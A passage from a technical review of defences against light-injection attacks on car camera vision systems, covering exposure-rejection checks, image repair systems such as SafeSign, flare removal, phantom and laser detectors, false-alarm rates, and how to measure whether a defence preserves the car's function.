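Pulsed light can exploit the merging of exposures because it can brighten one exposure and miss the next. Domeke and colleagues found that their attack of this kind, FLASH, can make the merged picture darker than it would be without any added light. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames became extremely dark compared with frames under steady light.

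The defence checks the exposures before the camera merges them. It compares a measure of each exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference. If an exposure differs greatly from the reference, the software leaves it out of the merged picture or gives it almost no weight.

The defence was tested on 756 simulated night scenes, each with a short, a medium and a long exposure, of which only the long one was corrupted. It found the corrupted exposure in every scene and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness deviation of the finished picture fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. Some loss is to be expected because the long exposure records the shadows best and the other two can't fully replace it.

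This is a good result on a narrow test. The corruption was always in the same place, and the defence can reject only one exposure per picture, so it would have trouble if pulses hit two of the three. Sudden but harmless changes in lighting could also trigger a rejection. The researchers relied on brightness, which is only an indirect measure, and did not check whether a classifier could read signs in the repaired pictures. They ran the defence in their own reconstruction software because commercial cameras don't give access to the separate exposures, so a carmaker would need the camera's manufacturer to build the check into the firmware.

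Domeke and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, shifting the timing of the exposures at random so that regular pulses can't keep hitting the same one. Another option is a sensor that captures bright and dark detail at the same time, for example with two light-sensitive elements in each pixel. FLASH doesn't target these sensors because they leave little or no gap between exposures to exploit.

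### Lamps that flicker between rows

Rejecting an exposure doesn't help when the damage occurs within a single exposure, as when a flickering lamp produces stripes in a rolling-shutter image. Defences against these row-readout attacks have received less attention. *SoK* lists seven studies of them, three of which propose no defence.

The most thorough solution is to use a global shutter sensor. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) explains that a global shutter, unlike a rolling shutter, exposes all pixels at the same time. A flickering lamp can then make whole frames brighter or darker, but it can't produce stripes. The injected light can still saturate or tint the picture. Guo and colleagues point out that CMOS sensors usually read row by row because they have no memory to hold each pixel's charge. A global shutter needs that storage, which makes the sensor more complex.

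On an ordinary sensor, a longer exposure smears the stripes until they fade. For a lamp whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, the share of the flicker that survives is:

remaining share = |sin(πN)| ÷ (πN)

If N, the number of flicker cycles in one exposure, is 0.5, 64% of the flicker remains. At N = 10.5, only 3% remains, and at any whole number the stripes disappear, leaving an even tint. But in daylight, a longer exposure saturates the image unless the lens lets in less light. It also blurs the scene, since a car at 50 km/h moves about 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. An attacker can also respond by making the lamp flicker more slowly.

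*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes how an attacker can light up chosen rows by switching a laser on only while the sensor exposes them. Starting each frame at a slightly unpredictable moment might also help, because the stripes would land somewhere else each time. That would probably not be enough, since Guo and colleagues' attack caused misreadings in more than half of the frames even without timing control. Reading the rows in a random order would be a stronger defence in principle, because it would break a wide stripe into thin lines that software could fill in from the clean rows between them.

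No single exposure time is best against every attack. A long exposure smooths out the stripes from a flickering lamp, but it records the full pattern of a persistence-of-vision display if it lasts at least one rotation. A shorter exposure records only a fragment of that pattern but makes the lamp's stripes sharper.

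## Repairing the image after capture

Software can try to repair a picture after the camera records it. This needs no new parts, so a carmaker could add it to existing vehicles with an update. In saturated pixels, though, the software can only fill in what is likely based on its training images, which may differ from what was on the road.

### A speed limit with one digit missing

Suppose a lamp washes out the first digit of a speed-limit sign and leaves the 0. The sign could be a 30, a 50 or an 80. Every pixel of the missing digit reads 255 whichever digit it was. Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior expectations, shows what follows:

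P(digit | picture) ∝ P(picture | digit) × P(digit)

P(picture | digit) is the same for all three digits, so the result depends only on P(digit), which the software learns from its training images. Suppose half of the training signs were 50s, 30% were 30s and 20% were 80s. If real roads have the same mix, the best policy is to paint a 5 every time, which is right half the time. Software that picks a digit at random in those proportions is right in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of cases. Either way, the result is a crisp sign that a classifier will probably read with confidence. A network trained to minimise the average squared error would instead paint a blurred mixture of the digits, which is visibly wrong.

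Most damage is less severe. The digit may survive in a colour channel that the lamp doesn't saturate, or as black ink that stays dark after the white background has saturated. If the pixel values in daylight are 120 for the background and 12 for the ink, a lamp slightly brighter than daylight saturates the background, but saturating the ink takes a lamp about 20 times as bright as daylight. The gap between these two levels is smaller when the light goes straight into the lens.

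When the digit really is gone, the missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as another picture of the same sign.

### How SafeSign works

Cao and colleagues built their repair system, SafeSign, to combine several images. It processes them before they reach the sign recogniser, which stays unchanged. To train SafeSign, the researchers cropped signs from public photographs, resized them to 64 × 64 pixels and made extra copies with different angles, brightness, saturation and contrast.

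They then needed pictures of signs under attack. They generated these with a U-Net, a neural network that shrinks an image and builds it up again:

contaminated sign = authentic sign + (pattern × mask)

The mask is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to parts of the sign, covering between one sixteenth and one half of it. The U-Net learned to produce patterns that fool the recogniser and differ from one another. Without training for variety, the patterns were too similar, and the repair network learned less from them.

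The repair network takes several pictures at once and extracts visual features from each. It then averages each colour channel's features into a single number, uses these numbers to calculate how useful each channel is, and scales the features accordingly. This should help when a laser spoils only one colour.

A self-attention stage then combines the views:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are three learned versions of the pictures' features, and d is the length of the vectors in K. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each view is to the others. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the network uses these weights to mix the features in V. The output is one repaired 64 × 64 image of the sign. The researchers reported that their attention module raised accuracy by 19.9%.

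### SafeSign's results

The tests covered infrared spots, laser lines, shapes made with reflected sunlight, and projected graffiti, with 3,000 contaminated images of each. The signs came from German, Chinese and Persian collections, and the recognisers were YOLO5, LeNet and GoogleNet. After repair, average accuracy was 94.7%, less than 1.4% below the accuracy for authentic signs. Applying the repair to authentic signs changed accuracy by less than 0.5% on average.

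Accuracy before repair was 39.9% if the 54.8% improvement that Cao and colleagues report is in percentage points, or 61.2% if it is a relative increase. They don't specify which, but percentage points seem more likely, since they report other gaps between accuracies that way.

Either reading implies a minimum defence success rate. If the repair spoiled none of the signs that the recogniser already read correctly, it must have rescued (94.7 − 39.9) ÷ (100 − 39.9), or 91%, of the misread ones. With the relative reading, the minimum is 86%. If the repair did spoil some signs, it must have rescued more.

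The researchers also compared SafeSign with adversarial training, or retraining the recogniser on attacked images. In tests on all four kinds of light, accuracy was noticeably lower than SafeSign's when the recogniser was trained on one kind, and still 13.8% lower when it was trained on all four. They attribute this to light patches making signs of the same type look more varied and signs of different types look more alike. The comparison may be uneven, though, because SafeSign used several pictures for each answer, while the retrained recogniser apparently used one.

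### Six pictures of which sign?

SafeSign's accuracy levelled off at around 95% once it had six pictures. Cao and colleagues write that the images in each input are "randomly selected from the m-th sign type", and they describe no other grouping for the tests. If they also tested SafeSign this way, they sorted the pictures by the correct answer before SafeSign processed them. A car can't do that, because it doesn't yet know the sign type.

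This grouping would also make the missing digit much easier to recover. Six pictures drawn from all 30 signs in a dataset can show six different signs with the light in different places, and some will probably show the 3 intact. On the road, the six frames show the same sign, so if the lamp stays fixed on the 3, the digit is missing from all of them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could inflate the result. Suppose the recogniser can read 39.9% of contaminated pictures, and whether it can read one is independent of the others. The chance that it can read at least one of six is then:

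1 − 0.601⁶ = 95.3%

So a module that picked out the readable picture and repaired nothing would do about as well as SafeSign. Attention weights are well suited to this kind of selection. SafeSign may not work this way, but the published tests can't rule it out. A fair test would use consecutive frames of one physical sign with the same light on it throughout.

A second weakness is that the repair network is trained only to minimise the recogniser's error on the repaired image, without comparing that image with the clean one. An image that the recogniser correctly labels "30" counts as a success even if a person can't see a 3 in it. The researchers did check that repaired and authentic images produce similar features inside the recogniser, but testing with a different recogniser or human readers would be a stronger check.

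The attacks also appear to be digital. The researchers generated light patches from published designs and describe no photographs of lit signs. Their training equation adds a pattern to a finished image, with no exposure control or clipping, so a real lamp could cause damage that SafeSign was not trained to repair.

### Using earlier frames

*DriveGuard* (Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2021) had already tried real video sequences. Its system is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. One version uses only the current frame, and another also uses features from the previous frame. About a quarter of the training images were clean, so that the network would learn to leave clean images alone.

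One test of single-frame and two-frame repair used random noise, stray lines and blank regions instead of projected light, and measured how well a segmentation model labelled each pixel as road, car, person and so on. Across five levels of damage, from none to extreme, the model labelled an average of 67.9% of pixels correctly after two-frame repair and 61.5% after single-frame repair. On clean images, its accuracy after two-frame repair matched the 74.9% it achieved without repair. Only the two-frame repair recovered road markings hidden by blank regions.

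Repairing a frame from the previous one depends on the previous frame showing what the current one has lost. It may do so if the attack is a brief flash, but a steady lamp spoils both frames. The car also moves between frames, so the software has to line them up.

In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) tested how precisely a clean copy must align with the damaged image. They digitally covered 10–30% of each driving image to imitate paint, stickers and mud on the lens, then filled the gaps with pixels from the clean copy. They measured recall, the share of objects found in the clean image that the detector also found in the repaired one. With perfect alignment, recall was 0.967. A shift of two pixels lowered it to 0.802, and a shift of 40 pixels lowered it to 0.578, slightly below the 0.588 for unrepaired images. The perfectly aligned copy was the clean version of the same frame, which a car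 would never have.

### Flashing lights and flare removal

Bright lamps also cause flare, which includes streaks, haze and ghost images. The research behind *PaniCar* was prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with emergency lights on its roof. The tested detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but it fluctuated when the lights were flashing and at times fell below 0.4, low enough for a system to miss the car.

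In another recording, the lamp's brightness and the detectors' confidence fluctuated about 1.3 times per second. The effect was strongest in the dark. Object trackers, which link detections from one frame to the next, did not smooth it out. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, so they could not establish what caused the crashes. They note that an attacker could use the same lights deliberately.

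Flare-removal software is a possible remedy. According to *PaniCar*, existing methods improve picture quality on two standard measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared difference between two images, and structural similarity (SSIM) compares their brightness, contrast and structure. The researchers ran four of these methods on night-time videos from YouTube, then measured how confidently two detectors found cars. They also tested their own system, Caracetamol.

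| Treatment | Faster R-CNN, average confidence | YOLOv3, average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Flare7K | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Flare7K++ | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ILFR | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| HTNN | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Caracetamol's denoiser alone | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Retrained detector alone | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Denoiser and retrained detector | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Flare removal lowered the average confidence in six of the eight combinations of removal method and detector, left it unchanged in one and raised it by 0.01 in the other. The researchers conclude only that flare removal doesn't improve detection significantly.

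*FlareX* (2025) is more encouraging, with examples in which bicycles and motorcycles become detectable after flare removal. *Disentangle Nighttime Lens Flares* (2025) reports better segmentation after removing glow and ghosts together. However, a few example images don't establish the average effect, and neither study is about emergency lights.

Caracetamol first removes flashing lights from the frame, using a denoiser trained on about 1,000 images with such lights and 1,000 without. The cleaned frame goes to a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial lights added. The original detector processes the untouched frame in parallel, and a final stage combines both sets of detections. The figures in the table are for the retrained copy, before this final stage.

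Retraining accounted for almost all of the gain with Faster R-CNN, whereas YOLOv3 needed both the denoiser and the retraining. A third detector, SSD, improved only from 0.49 to 0.56.

Average confidence is a poor measure of detection. With Caracetamol, the share of YOLOv3's detections with confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the threshold the car uses. The researchers did not count false detections, so a detector that became more confident about everything would also have scored well. The denoiser's training images with flashing lights came from the same YouTube collection as the test videos, which may have made the test easier.

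### Diffusion models and invented objects

A diffusion model removes noise from an image step by step, so it has to learn what pictures usually look like. In diffusion-based purification, software adds noise to an attacked image to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to turn the result back into a likely image. The method was designed for faint changes spread across a picture. Masking a bright laser line takes much more noise, which can also erase a traffic sign in the image.

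Researchers disagree about how much noise to use. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, argue that adding the same amount everywhere damages normal pixels and causes wrong answers, so they vary the amount across the image. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, found that more noise made the defence stronger, as long as a correction step kept the result close to the original. Varying the noise seems better suited to a small spot of light, but neither study tested projected light.

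Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, tackled larger disturbances by modelling how the damage occurs. Their method searches for a clean image x and a disturbance ε that together explain the attacked image. It maximises:

log P(x) + log P(ε) + log P(attacked image | x, ε)

P(x) is high if the clean image looks realistic, and P(ε) is high if the disturbance is plausible. The last term is high if applying the disturbance to the clean image reproduces what the camera recorded. This term stops the method from replacing the sign with a different but equally realistic one.

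The method averaged 70.8% accuracy under attack on German traffic signs with blur, covered areas or distortion, compared with 43.2% for standard purification and 33.8% for adversarial training. The defender must know the type of disturbance in advance, but doesn't need to know its details.

In principle, the same method could model the damage with the camera formula, including its gain and clipping. This should work well for unsaturated pixels, where the recorded value limits the possible combinations of scene and lamp. It would not recover the missing digit, because a 3, a 5 and an 8 would all fit the recorded block of 255s equally well.

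Choudhry and Das show what such guesses do to a detector. Their covered lens is a useful stand-in for complete saturation, because nothing of the scene survives in the covered area. They compared several ways of filling it in:

| Repair | SSIM | Recall | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.588 | 0.39 |
| Telea, which extends the surrounding colours | 0.849 | 0.607 | 0.36 |
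| LaMa, a neural network for filling gaps | 0.845 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model | 0.731 | 0.339 | 1.42 |

A false detection is an object that the detector reports but did not find in the clean image. After the Stable Diffusion repair, the detector made more than three times as many false detections per image as with no repair, and it found far fewer of the real objects. The comparison isn't exact, because Stable Diffusion was tested on 400 images with large covered areas, while the other rows also include 100 images with scattered dots, but the gap is too large to ignore. Telea and LaMa have almost the same SSIM but differ clearly in recall, so a picture-quality score is a poor guide to what the detector will find.

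Repairs can also damage images that were fine, as the diffusion model did in Zhang and colleagues' laser tests. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), NutNet, a defence that processes images before recognition, partly countered the attack but reduced the detection rate for ordinary signs to 4%. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes a drop in accuracy caused by diffusion-based repair. According to *FlowPure* (2025), researchers have also frequently overestimated how well diffusion-based purification resists attacks.

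Choudhry and Das tried to limit the harm from bad repairs by adding a quality gate. A repaired image passes only if the detector finds at least as many of the real objects as before the repair, reports no more false ones, and the image's SSIM is at least 0.5. The gate rejected 82.2% of the Stable Diffusion repairs and 13.6% of the LaMa repairs. It prevents harm almost by definition because it compares each repair with the clean image, but a car under attack has no clean image and so couldn't use this gate.

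For use on the road, they suggest checking repairs against earlier frames and other sensors, but they have not tested this. Such checks might catch a car invented by the repair, because LiDAR would not detect one there. A wrong digit on a speed limit sign is harder to catch, because LiDAR measures the same flat surface whether the sign shows 30 or 50. The vehicle would need an earlier frame with the digit intact or a map that lists the speed limit.

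## Detecting injected light instead of removing it

Detecting injected light is easier than removing it, because a detector doesn't have to reconstruct what the light has hidden. It can still miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

Most detectors depend on a cue, a feature that injected light has and ordinary scenes lack. Different light sources leave different cues, so a detector designed for one source can miss another completely.

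### GhostBusters and projected signs

GhostBusters, the phantom detector that Nassi and colleagues built in 2020, checks whether a sign found by the car's software is real or projected. It needs only the camera. Four small neural networks examine one cue each:

- The light network gets the brightness of every pixel. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- The context network gets the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
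- The surface network gets the sign in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- The depth network gets a map of how far each part of the picture moved between frames. As the car drives, near objects shift more than distant ones, but a projection moves together with the wall behind it.

A fifth network combines the results of the other four. The researchers split the task because a single network would rely mostly on brightness, the most obvious cue, and fail whenever brightness was misleading. On 90% of the samples, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others.

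The team filmed city streets at night with a dashcam to get images of real signs, and drove past signs projected onto nine surfaces to get images of phantoms. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms with no false alarms. A single network caught 97.6%, so it missed four times as many.

The researchers tuned the detector's alarm threshold to get zero false alarms, so it might well raise some on new roads. Also, a detector that raises no false alarms on n clean images could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit would be 0.06% if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, but some showed phantoms, so the limit is higher.

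GhostBusters is also designed to detect fake signs, not real signs with light on them. A real stop sign with a laser spot on it stands on a real post at the right depth, so the context and depth networks would not flag it. The other two networks might detect the spot, but their training images contained only ordinary signs and projected ones.

### Speckle from infrared lasers

*Invisible Reflections* covers attacks that shine an infrared laser on a real sign. An infrared-cut filter would block the light, but the researchers wanted a defence for cameras that use infrared to see in the dark.

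The detector uses two cues. One is speckle, the grainy pattern that appears when laser light scatters off a rough surface and the scattered waves interfere. The other is the false colour that infrared light takes on in the image, which was orange by day and purple at night on the tested camera.

The software crops the sign from the picture and keeps only the areas with a suspicious colour. It then uses a blurring filter to separate smooth areas from grainy ones. It raises an alarm if more than 1% of the cropped region is grainy.

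The team tested the detector on 75 attacked and 75 clean images taken by day, and the same number of each taken at night. By day, it caught 96% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean images. At night, it caught 92%, with 6.7% false alarms. The study's summary combines the daytime detection rate with the night-time false-alarm rate, so its figures match neither test.

The samples are small, and the daytime false-alarm rate comes from two images out of 75, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The colour ranges came from the same camera used in the test, and another camera would need its own. In the driving tests that supplied some of the images, the car started 12 metres from the sign, a distance it would cover in less than a second at 50 km/h.

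### Visible beams and fixed patterns

Laser Guard, by Chi and Msahli, targets visible laser beams and spots. They assembled thousands of images from two known attacks and found that the laser patches were large, high in contrast and low in variance (brightness changes little within a patch). Laser Guard first estimates which area the laser covers, then tests statistically whether that area is abnormal. It filtered out about 70–75% of attacked street signs and 80% of other attacked objects, in tens of milliseconds per image.

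Both detectors are meant for lasers, but one relies on low variance and the other on speckle, which is almost the opposite. The test images may explain the difference. Chi and Msahli describe beams and spots "planted on images", and a beam drawn by software is smooth unless someone adds grain. A real laser on a rough sign might therefore fit Laser Guard's criterion less well than the test images did.

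Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* describes a 2026 detector that combines statistics with geometric features. It was built for attacks that use fixed patterns, either bright streaks or neon-green circles, which the attacker doesn't have to adjust constantly. Simple filters and colour analysis can find the obvious patterns, but fainter ones require shape analysis. The detector was over 90% accurate on the kind of compact computer that might fit in a vehicle.

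Accuracy is hard to interpret because it combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. If half the test images are attacked, a detector with 90% accuracy might catch 80% of attacks and raise no false alarms, or catch every attack and raise false alarms on 20% of clean images. The second detector would be unusable in a car. Fixed patterns also make detection easier, since the attacker keeps using the shapes the detector was designed to find.

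### Infrared light without speckle

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* used an infrared lamp to put a pattern on the sign. Lamp light is incoherent (its waves are not in step), so it doesn't produce strong speckle. The speckle detector should therefore miss this attack even if the false colour is the same, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they didn't have the detector's code.

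One proposed detector counts the shapes in the image of a sign. Most signs consist of a few simple shapes, and an injected infrared pattern adds many more. The detector uses Segment Anything, a neural network that divides a picture into regions, to count the shapes, and raises an alarm if there are too many.

With a stationary camera, only about 2% of attacks got past the detector, and none of the 54 clean images set off an alarm. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99%. With a moving car, F1 fell to 85%, 25.3% of attacks got through, and 3.4% of the 476 clean images set off false alarms. The researchers blame distance, because some of these images showed the sign from up to 30 metres away, where it was too small to divide up reliably.

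The best threshold was 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving one. A real car would have to adjust the threshold to the size of the sign in the image. The researchers also chose both thresholds using the images they tested on, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. The method also depends on the attack using a complicated pattern. The infrared laser attack used a single round spot, which adds very few shapes, so counting them would probably not reveal it.

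*The Spectrum Strikes Back* proposes another cue for detecting its spinning infrared display. The software finds areas where red, green and blue are all saturated, then checks the pixels around them. On the study's Sony sensor, infrared affects red and blue more than green, so an excess of very bright red and blue values in those surrounding pixels suggests an infrared source.

In a test on more than 180,000 images, this detector caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the sign, the size of the display and the lighting. It raised only two false alarms on about 27,000 clean images. That is by far the lowest nonzero rate measured among these detectors, but the images came from 30-second videos of a few scenes, so many were nearly identical. Other sensors respond differently to infrared and would need their own rule. The detector also searches only around saturated areas,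 so it misses light too weak to saturate the picture.

### Why certified patch defences fit badly

PatchCleanser is a more general defence that works whatever the injected light looks like, provided the attack is confined to a small patch, such as a sticker. It masks different parts of the picture in two rounds and checks whether the classifier's output stays the same. If the mask is larger than the patch, at least one mask position hides the patch completely. When the outputs agree, PatchCleanser can certify the result as safe.

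Masking works for objects that are recognisable from any large part, such as a dog with one ear covered. But a speed-limit sign loses its meaning when a mask covers the first digit, and the classifier may predict the same wrong number for every mask position.

*Invisible Reflections* tested PatchCleanser on simulated infrared laser spots about 10 pixels wide. With a 9-pixel mask, PatchCleanser issued wrong certificates in 54% of attacked cases and 13% of clean ones. The study's headline figure of 33.5% is the average of these two rates. The method requires a mask large enough to cover the spot, which this one was not. But a 12-pixel mask did worse, with wrong certificates in 71% of attacked cases and 29% of clean ones, or 50% on average.

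PatchCleanser also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 95% to 82% with the small mask and 66% with the large one. The results were worse on control images, where the light is present but harmless. One classifier correctly classified every lit stop sign without PatchCleanser and none with it, a preservation rate of 0%.

The near-infrared lamp causes a more basic problem because it lights the whole sign. A mask larger than the attack would hide the entire sign, leaving nothing to classify.

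### A thousand false alarms an hour

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a detector checks every frame and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones, the car gets 1,080 false alarms an hour. The measured rates give these totals:

| Detector | False alarms in the test | False alarms per hour at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle, day | 2 of 75 | 2,880 |
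| Speckle, night | 5 of 75 | 7,200 |
| Shape counting, moving car | about 16 of 476 | about 3,600 |
| Red and blue excess | 2 of about 27,000 | 8 |

The totals are too high for detectors that run only when a sign is in view. But even then, a 1% rate is a problem. A car that first sees a sign from 30 metres away at 50 km/h has it in view for about 65 frames. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

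1 − 0.99⁶⁵ = 48%

So about half of all ordinary signs would set off an alarm. Running several detectors to cover more light sources increases the number of false alarms. If five detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, and any one of them can trigger an alarm, the combined rate rises to 4.9% per frame.

The obvious remedy is to wait for several alarms. Suppose the car reacts only if three frames out of five raise one. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a given group of five is:

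10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

Checking a new group of frames each time a frame arrives gives about one false alarm an hour instead of 1,080. Grouping would also raise a detector's catch rate from 96% of attacked frames to 99.9% of attacked groups, but it adds a delay of up to a sixth of a second.

Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a sunset that gives a sign a suspicious orange tint in one will do so in the next. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next frame also raises one 90% of the time. The 1,080 false alarms would then come in about 108 runs, averaging ten frames each. About 81% of these runs would last at least three frames, so a rule that waits for three alarms in a row would still raise about 87 false alarms an hour. If errors were independent, it would raise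 about one every nine hours.

Missed attacks can cluster for the same reason. In one drive past a sign under the near-infrared lamp, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in all but one of the video's 163 frames. Checking whether the answer changes from frame to frame would hardly help against such an attack. To measure the benefit of combining frames, researchers would have to count false alarms per sign or per hour on long ordinary drives, rather than per image.

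Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good detector. Suppose one sign in 100,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacked signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. For every 100,000 signs, it raises about one true alarm and 100 false ones.

### What the car does after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to ignore the sign. This is right for a phantom, because there is no real sign to obey, but if the alarm was caused by a laser spot on a real stop sign, the car will fail to stop, which may be what the attacker wanted. An alarm should therefore indicate whether the sign looks fake or looks like a real sign with light projected onto it.

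A map or another sensor can sometimes replace the camera's reading, but the near-infrared study warns that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones, and that a car will probably brake if it detects a 20 km/h sign where the map lists 80. Always choosing the lower limit protects against a false 80 sign but lets an attacker slow traffic with a false 20.

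Slowing down gives the car more time and a closer view of the sign. Gentle slowing does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. A projected pedestrian made the Tesla that Nassi and colleagues tested slow from 18 to 14 miles per hour without any detector alarm, so a detector that makes the car brake for every suspected phantom would have the same effect as the phantom.

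Handing control to the driver helps against infrared attacks because the driver still sees an ordinary sign. But a car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about two seconds, which leaves little time for a driver who wasn't paying attention. Drivers who get dozens of false alarms an hour will probably ignore them or switch the system off. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it needs a safe state, such as stopping at the roadside.

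An attacker may want to cause the alarm itself, which can be easier than causing a misreading. *Invisible Reflections* reports that the tested models misread a stop sign at most 20% of the time when the laser was aimed at random parts of it, compared with 100% when its position was optimised. The speckle detector responds to the grain and colour wherever the spot falls, so an attacker who only wants to trigger it doesn't need to aim as carefully. A milder response than stopping, such as slowing gently while checking the map and later frames, gives this attacker less to gain, but it also protects the car less if the sign really does say stop.

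## What it means to preserve function

The preservation rate only compares labels. A defence can also change the picture that the model gets, the moment at which it recognises something, and what the car then does. Function can be preserved or lost at four levels:

- Image quality, or how closely the picture matches one taken without the defence.
- Recognition, or whether the model still gives the right label and puts its box in the right place.
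- Recognition distance, or how far away an object is when the model first recognises it, which determines how much time the car has left.
- Vehicle behaviour, or whether the car brakes, steers and informs the driver as it should.

Preserving one of these does not guarantee the next, and some losses never affect the car's behaviour.

### Better pictures without better detection

The mismatch between picture quality and detection in flare removal also appears with fog, which a simulator can add to a scene or leave out. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used a neural network and a much simpler method from 2009 to remove simulated fog, then ran a vehicle detector on the results. They measured picture quality with PSNR:

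PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error)

In light fog, the network's pictures had a PSNR of 26.43 dB and the older method's 12.95 dB, so the network's mean squared error was about 22 times smaller. But the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, was 0.609 with the network and 0.627 with the older method. The gap is small, so the safest reading is that the network's far better pictures gave the detector no advantage over the older method's. By PSNR and SSIM, the older method's pictures were even further from the clean scene than the untreated foggy ones, yet they raised mAP from 0.561 to 0.627. Panwar and colleagues think this is because the method boosts contrast, which helps the detector find outlines.

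Picture quality can also fall with little effect on detection. *SS-SFR* (2024) blurred simulated driving images until their sharpness fell by about half, and the performance of three detectors changed by no more than 0.58% to 1.93%, depending on the detector. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) compared almost 40 quality metrics with detector performance and found none practical for judging detection on compressed video.

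In March 2025, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2020-2024, a car-industry standard for image quality that defines test methods for vehicle cameras (IEEE, 2025). According to the IEEE Standards Association, the standard's working group aimed to reduce ambiguity in measuring images for both human and computer vision. *IEEE 2020*, a page by Imatest, a camera-testing company that helped write the standard, lists seven performance indicators: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, sharpness, flicker and contrast.

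These tests could show how much noise or flare a new filter adds, which would help explain a later drop in recognition, but they can't replace a recognition test. None of the seven indicators measures polarisation, so a camera with a polariser might do well on unpolarised test charts and still record a wet road differently at each angle.

### Late recognition and the car's memory

A car that approaches a sign from 60 metres away at 50 km/h records about 130 frames at 30 frames a second. Suppose the undefended model reads the sign in all of them, and the defended model fails to read it in 32. The preservation rate is 75% whichever frames those are. If the failures are spread evenly, the car first reads the sign at most about half a metre later than it would without the defence. If they are the first 32 frames, it first reads the sign 15 metres later.

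Infrared attacks produce this second pattern. In one test from *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, a small infrared display made a classifier misread a speed-limit sign in every frame at 10, 15 and 20 metres, but in only 0.12% of frames at 5 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last five metres in 0.36 seconds.

How a car uses a sign reading depends on its memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three cars still had the sign in memory. The fourth, which recognised stop signs but not speed limits, had lost it after 20 seconds. The other three displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign.

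If a car remembers the signs it reads, a defence that makes the model miss a sign in a few frames may do no harm, because one second of correct readings is enough. A false reading is more dangerous because the car may remember that too. Suppose a car gets four one-second chances to read a sign, with a 10% probability of error in each. If the errors are misses, the car misses the sign completely in 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of approaches. If they are wrong labels, at least one occurs in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of approaches. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a car may correct a false reading when it gets a better one. Even so, tests should count missed signs and wrong labels separately.

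Wang and colleagues also tried stickers designed to hide signs from the software. Only two of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked (6.67%), whereas the original studies had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against other models. The researchers watched the dashboard display rather than the brakes, and repeated each test only three times. Even so, the difference is too large to treat a model's error rate as a car's.

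### When the defence corrects an error

Sometimes the undefended model misreads a clean image that the defended model reads correctly. This raises the defended model's accuracy, but it counts as a false detection in Choudhry and Das's comparison with the clean image. The preservation rate excludes such cases.

For this requirement, it is best to leave the errors a defence corrects out of the preservation rate, because a correction on one road doesn't help a driver whose car misreads a different sign. Suppose the undefended model reads 960 of 1,000 clean signs correctly, and the defended model corrects 20 of the errors but makes 20 new ones. Accuracy stays at 96%, but the defended model reads only 940 of the original 960 signs correctly, a preservation rate of 97.9%. The corrections are still worth reporting as a separate benefit.

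A rising average can hide new errors in practice too. When Panwar and colleagues trained a detector on moderate fog and tested it in the same fog, its mAP was 0.716, higher than the 0.692 of a detector trained and tested on clear images. The fog-trained detector found more of the vehicles, but 77.3% of its detections were correct, compared with 80.8% for the detector trained on clear images.

### When the label survives but confidence falls

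Suppose a car acts on a sign only if the model's confidence is at least 0.70, and a defence lowers the confidence for a correctly read sign from 0.97 to 0.72. The car still acts on the right label, so the defence has preserved function for that image. But dusk or drizzle might now push the confidence below the threshold.

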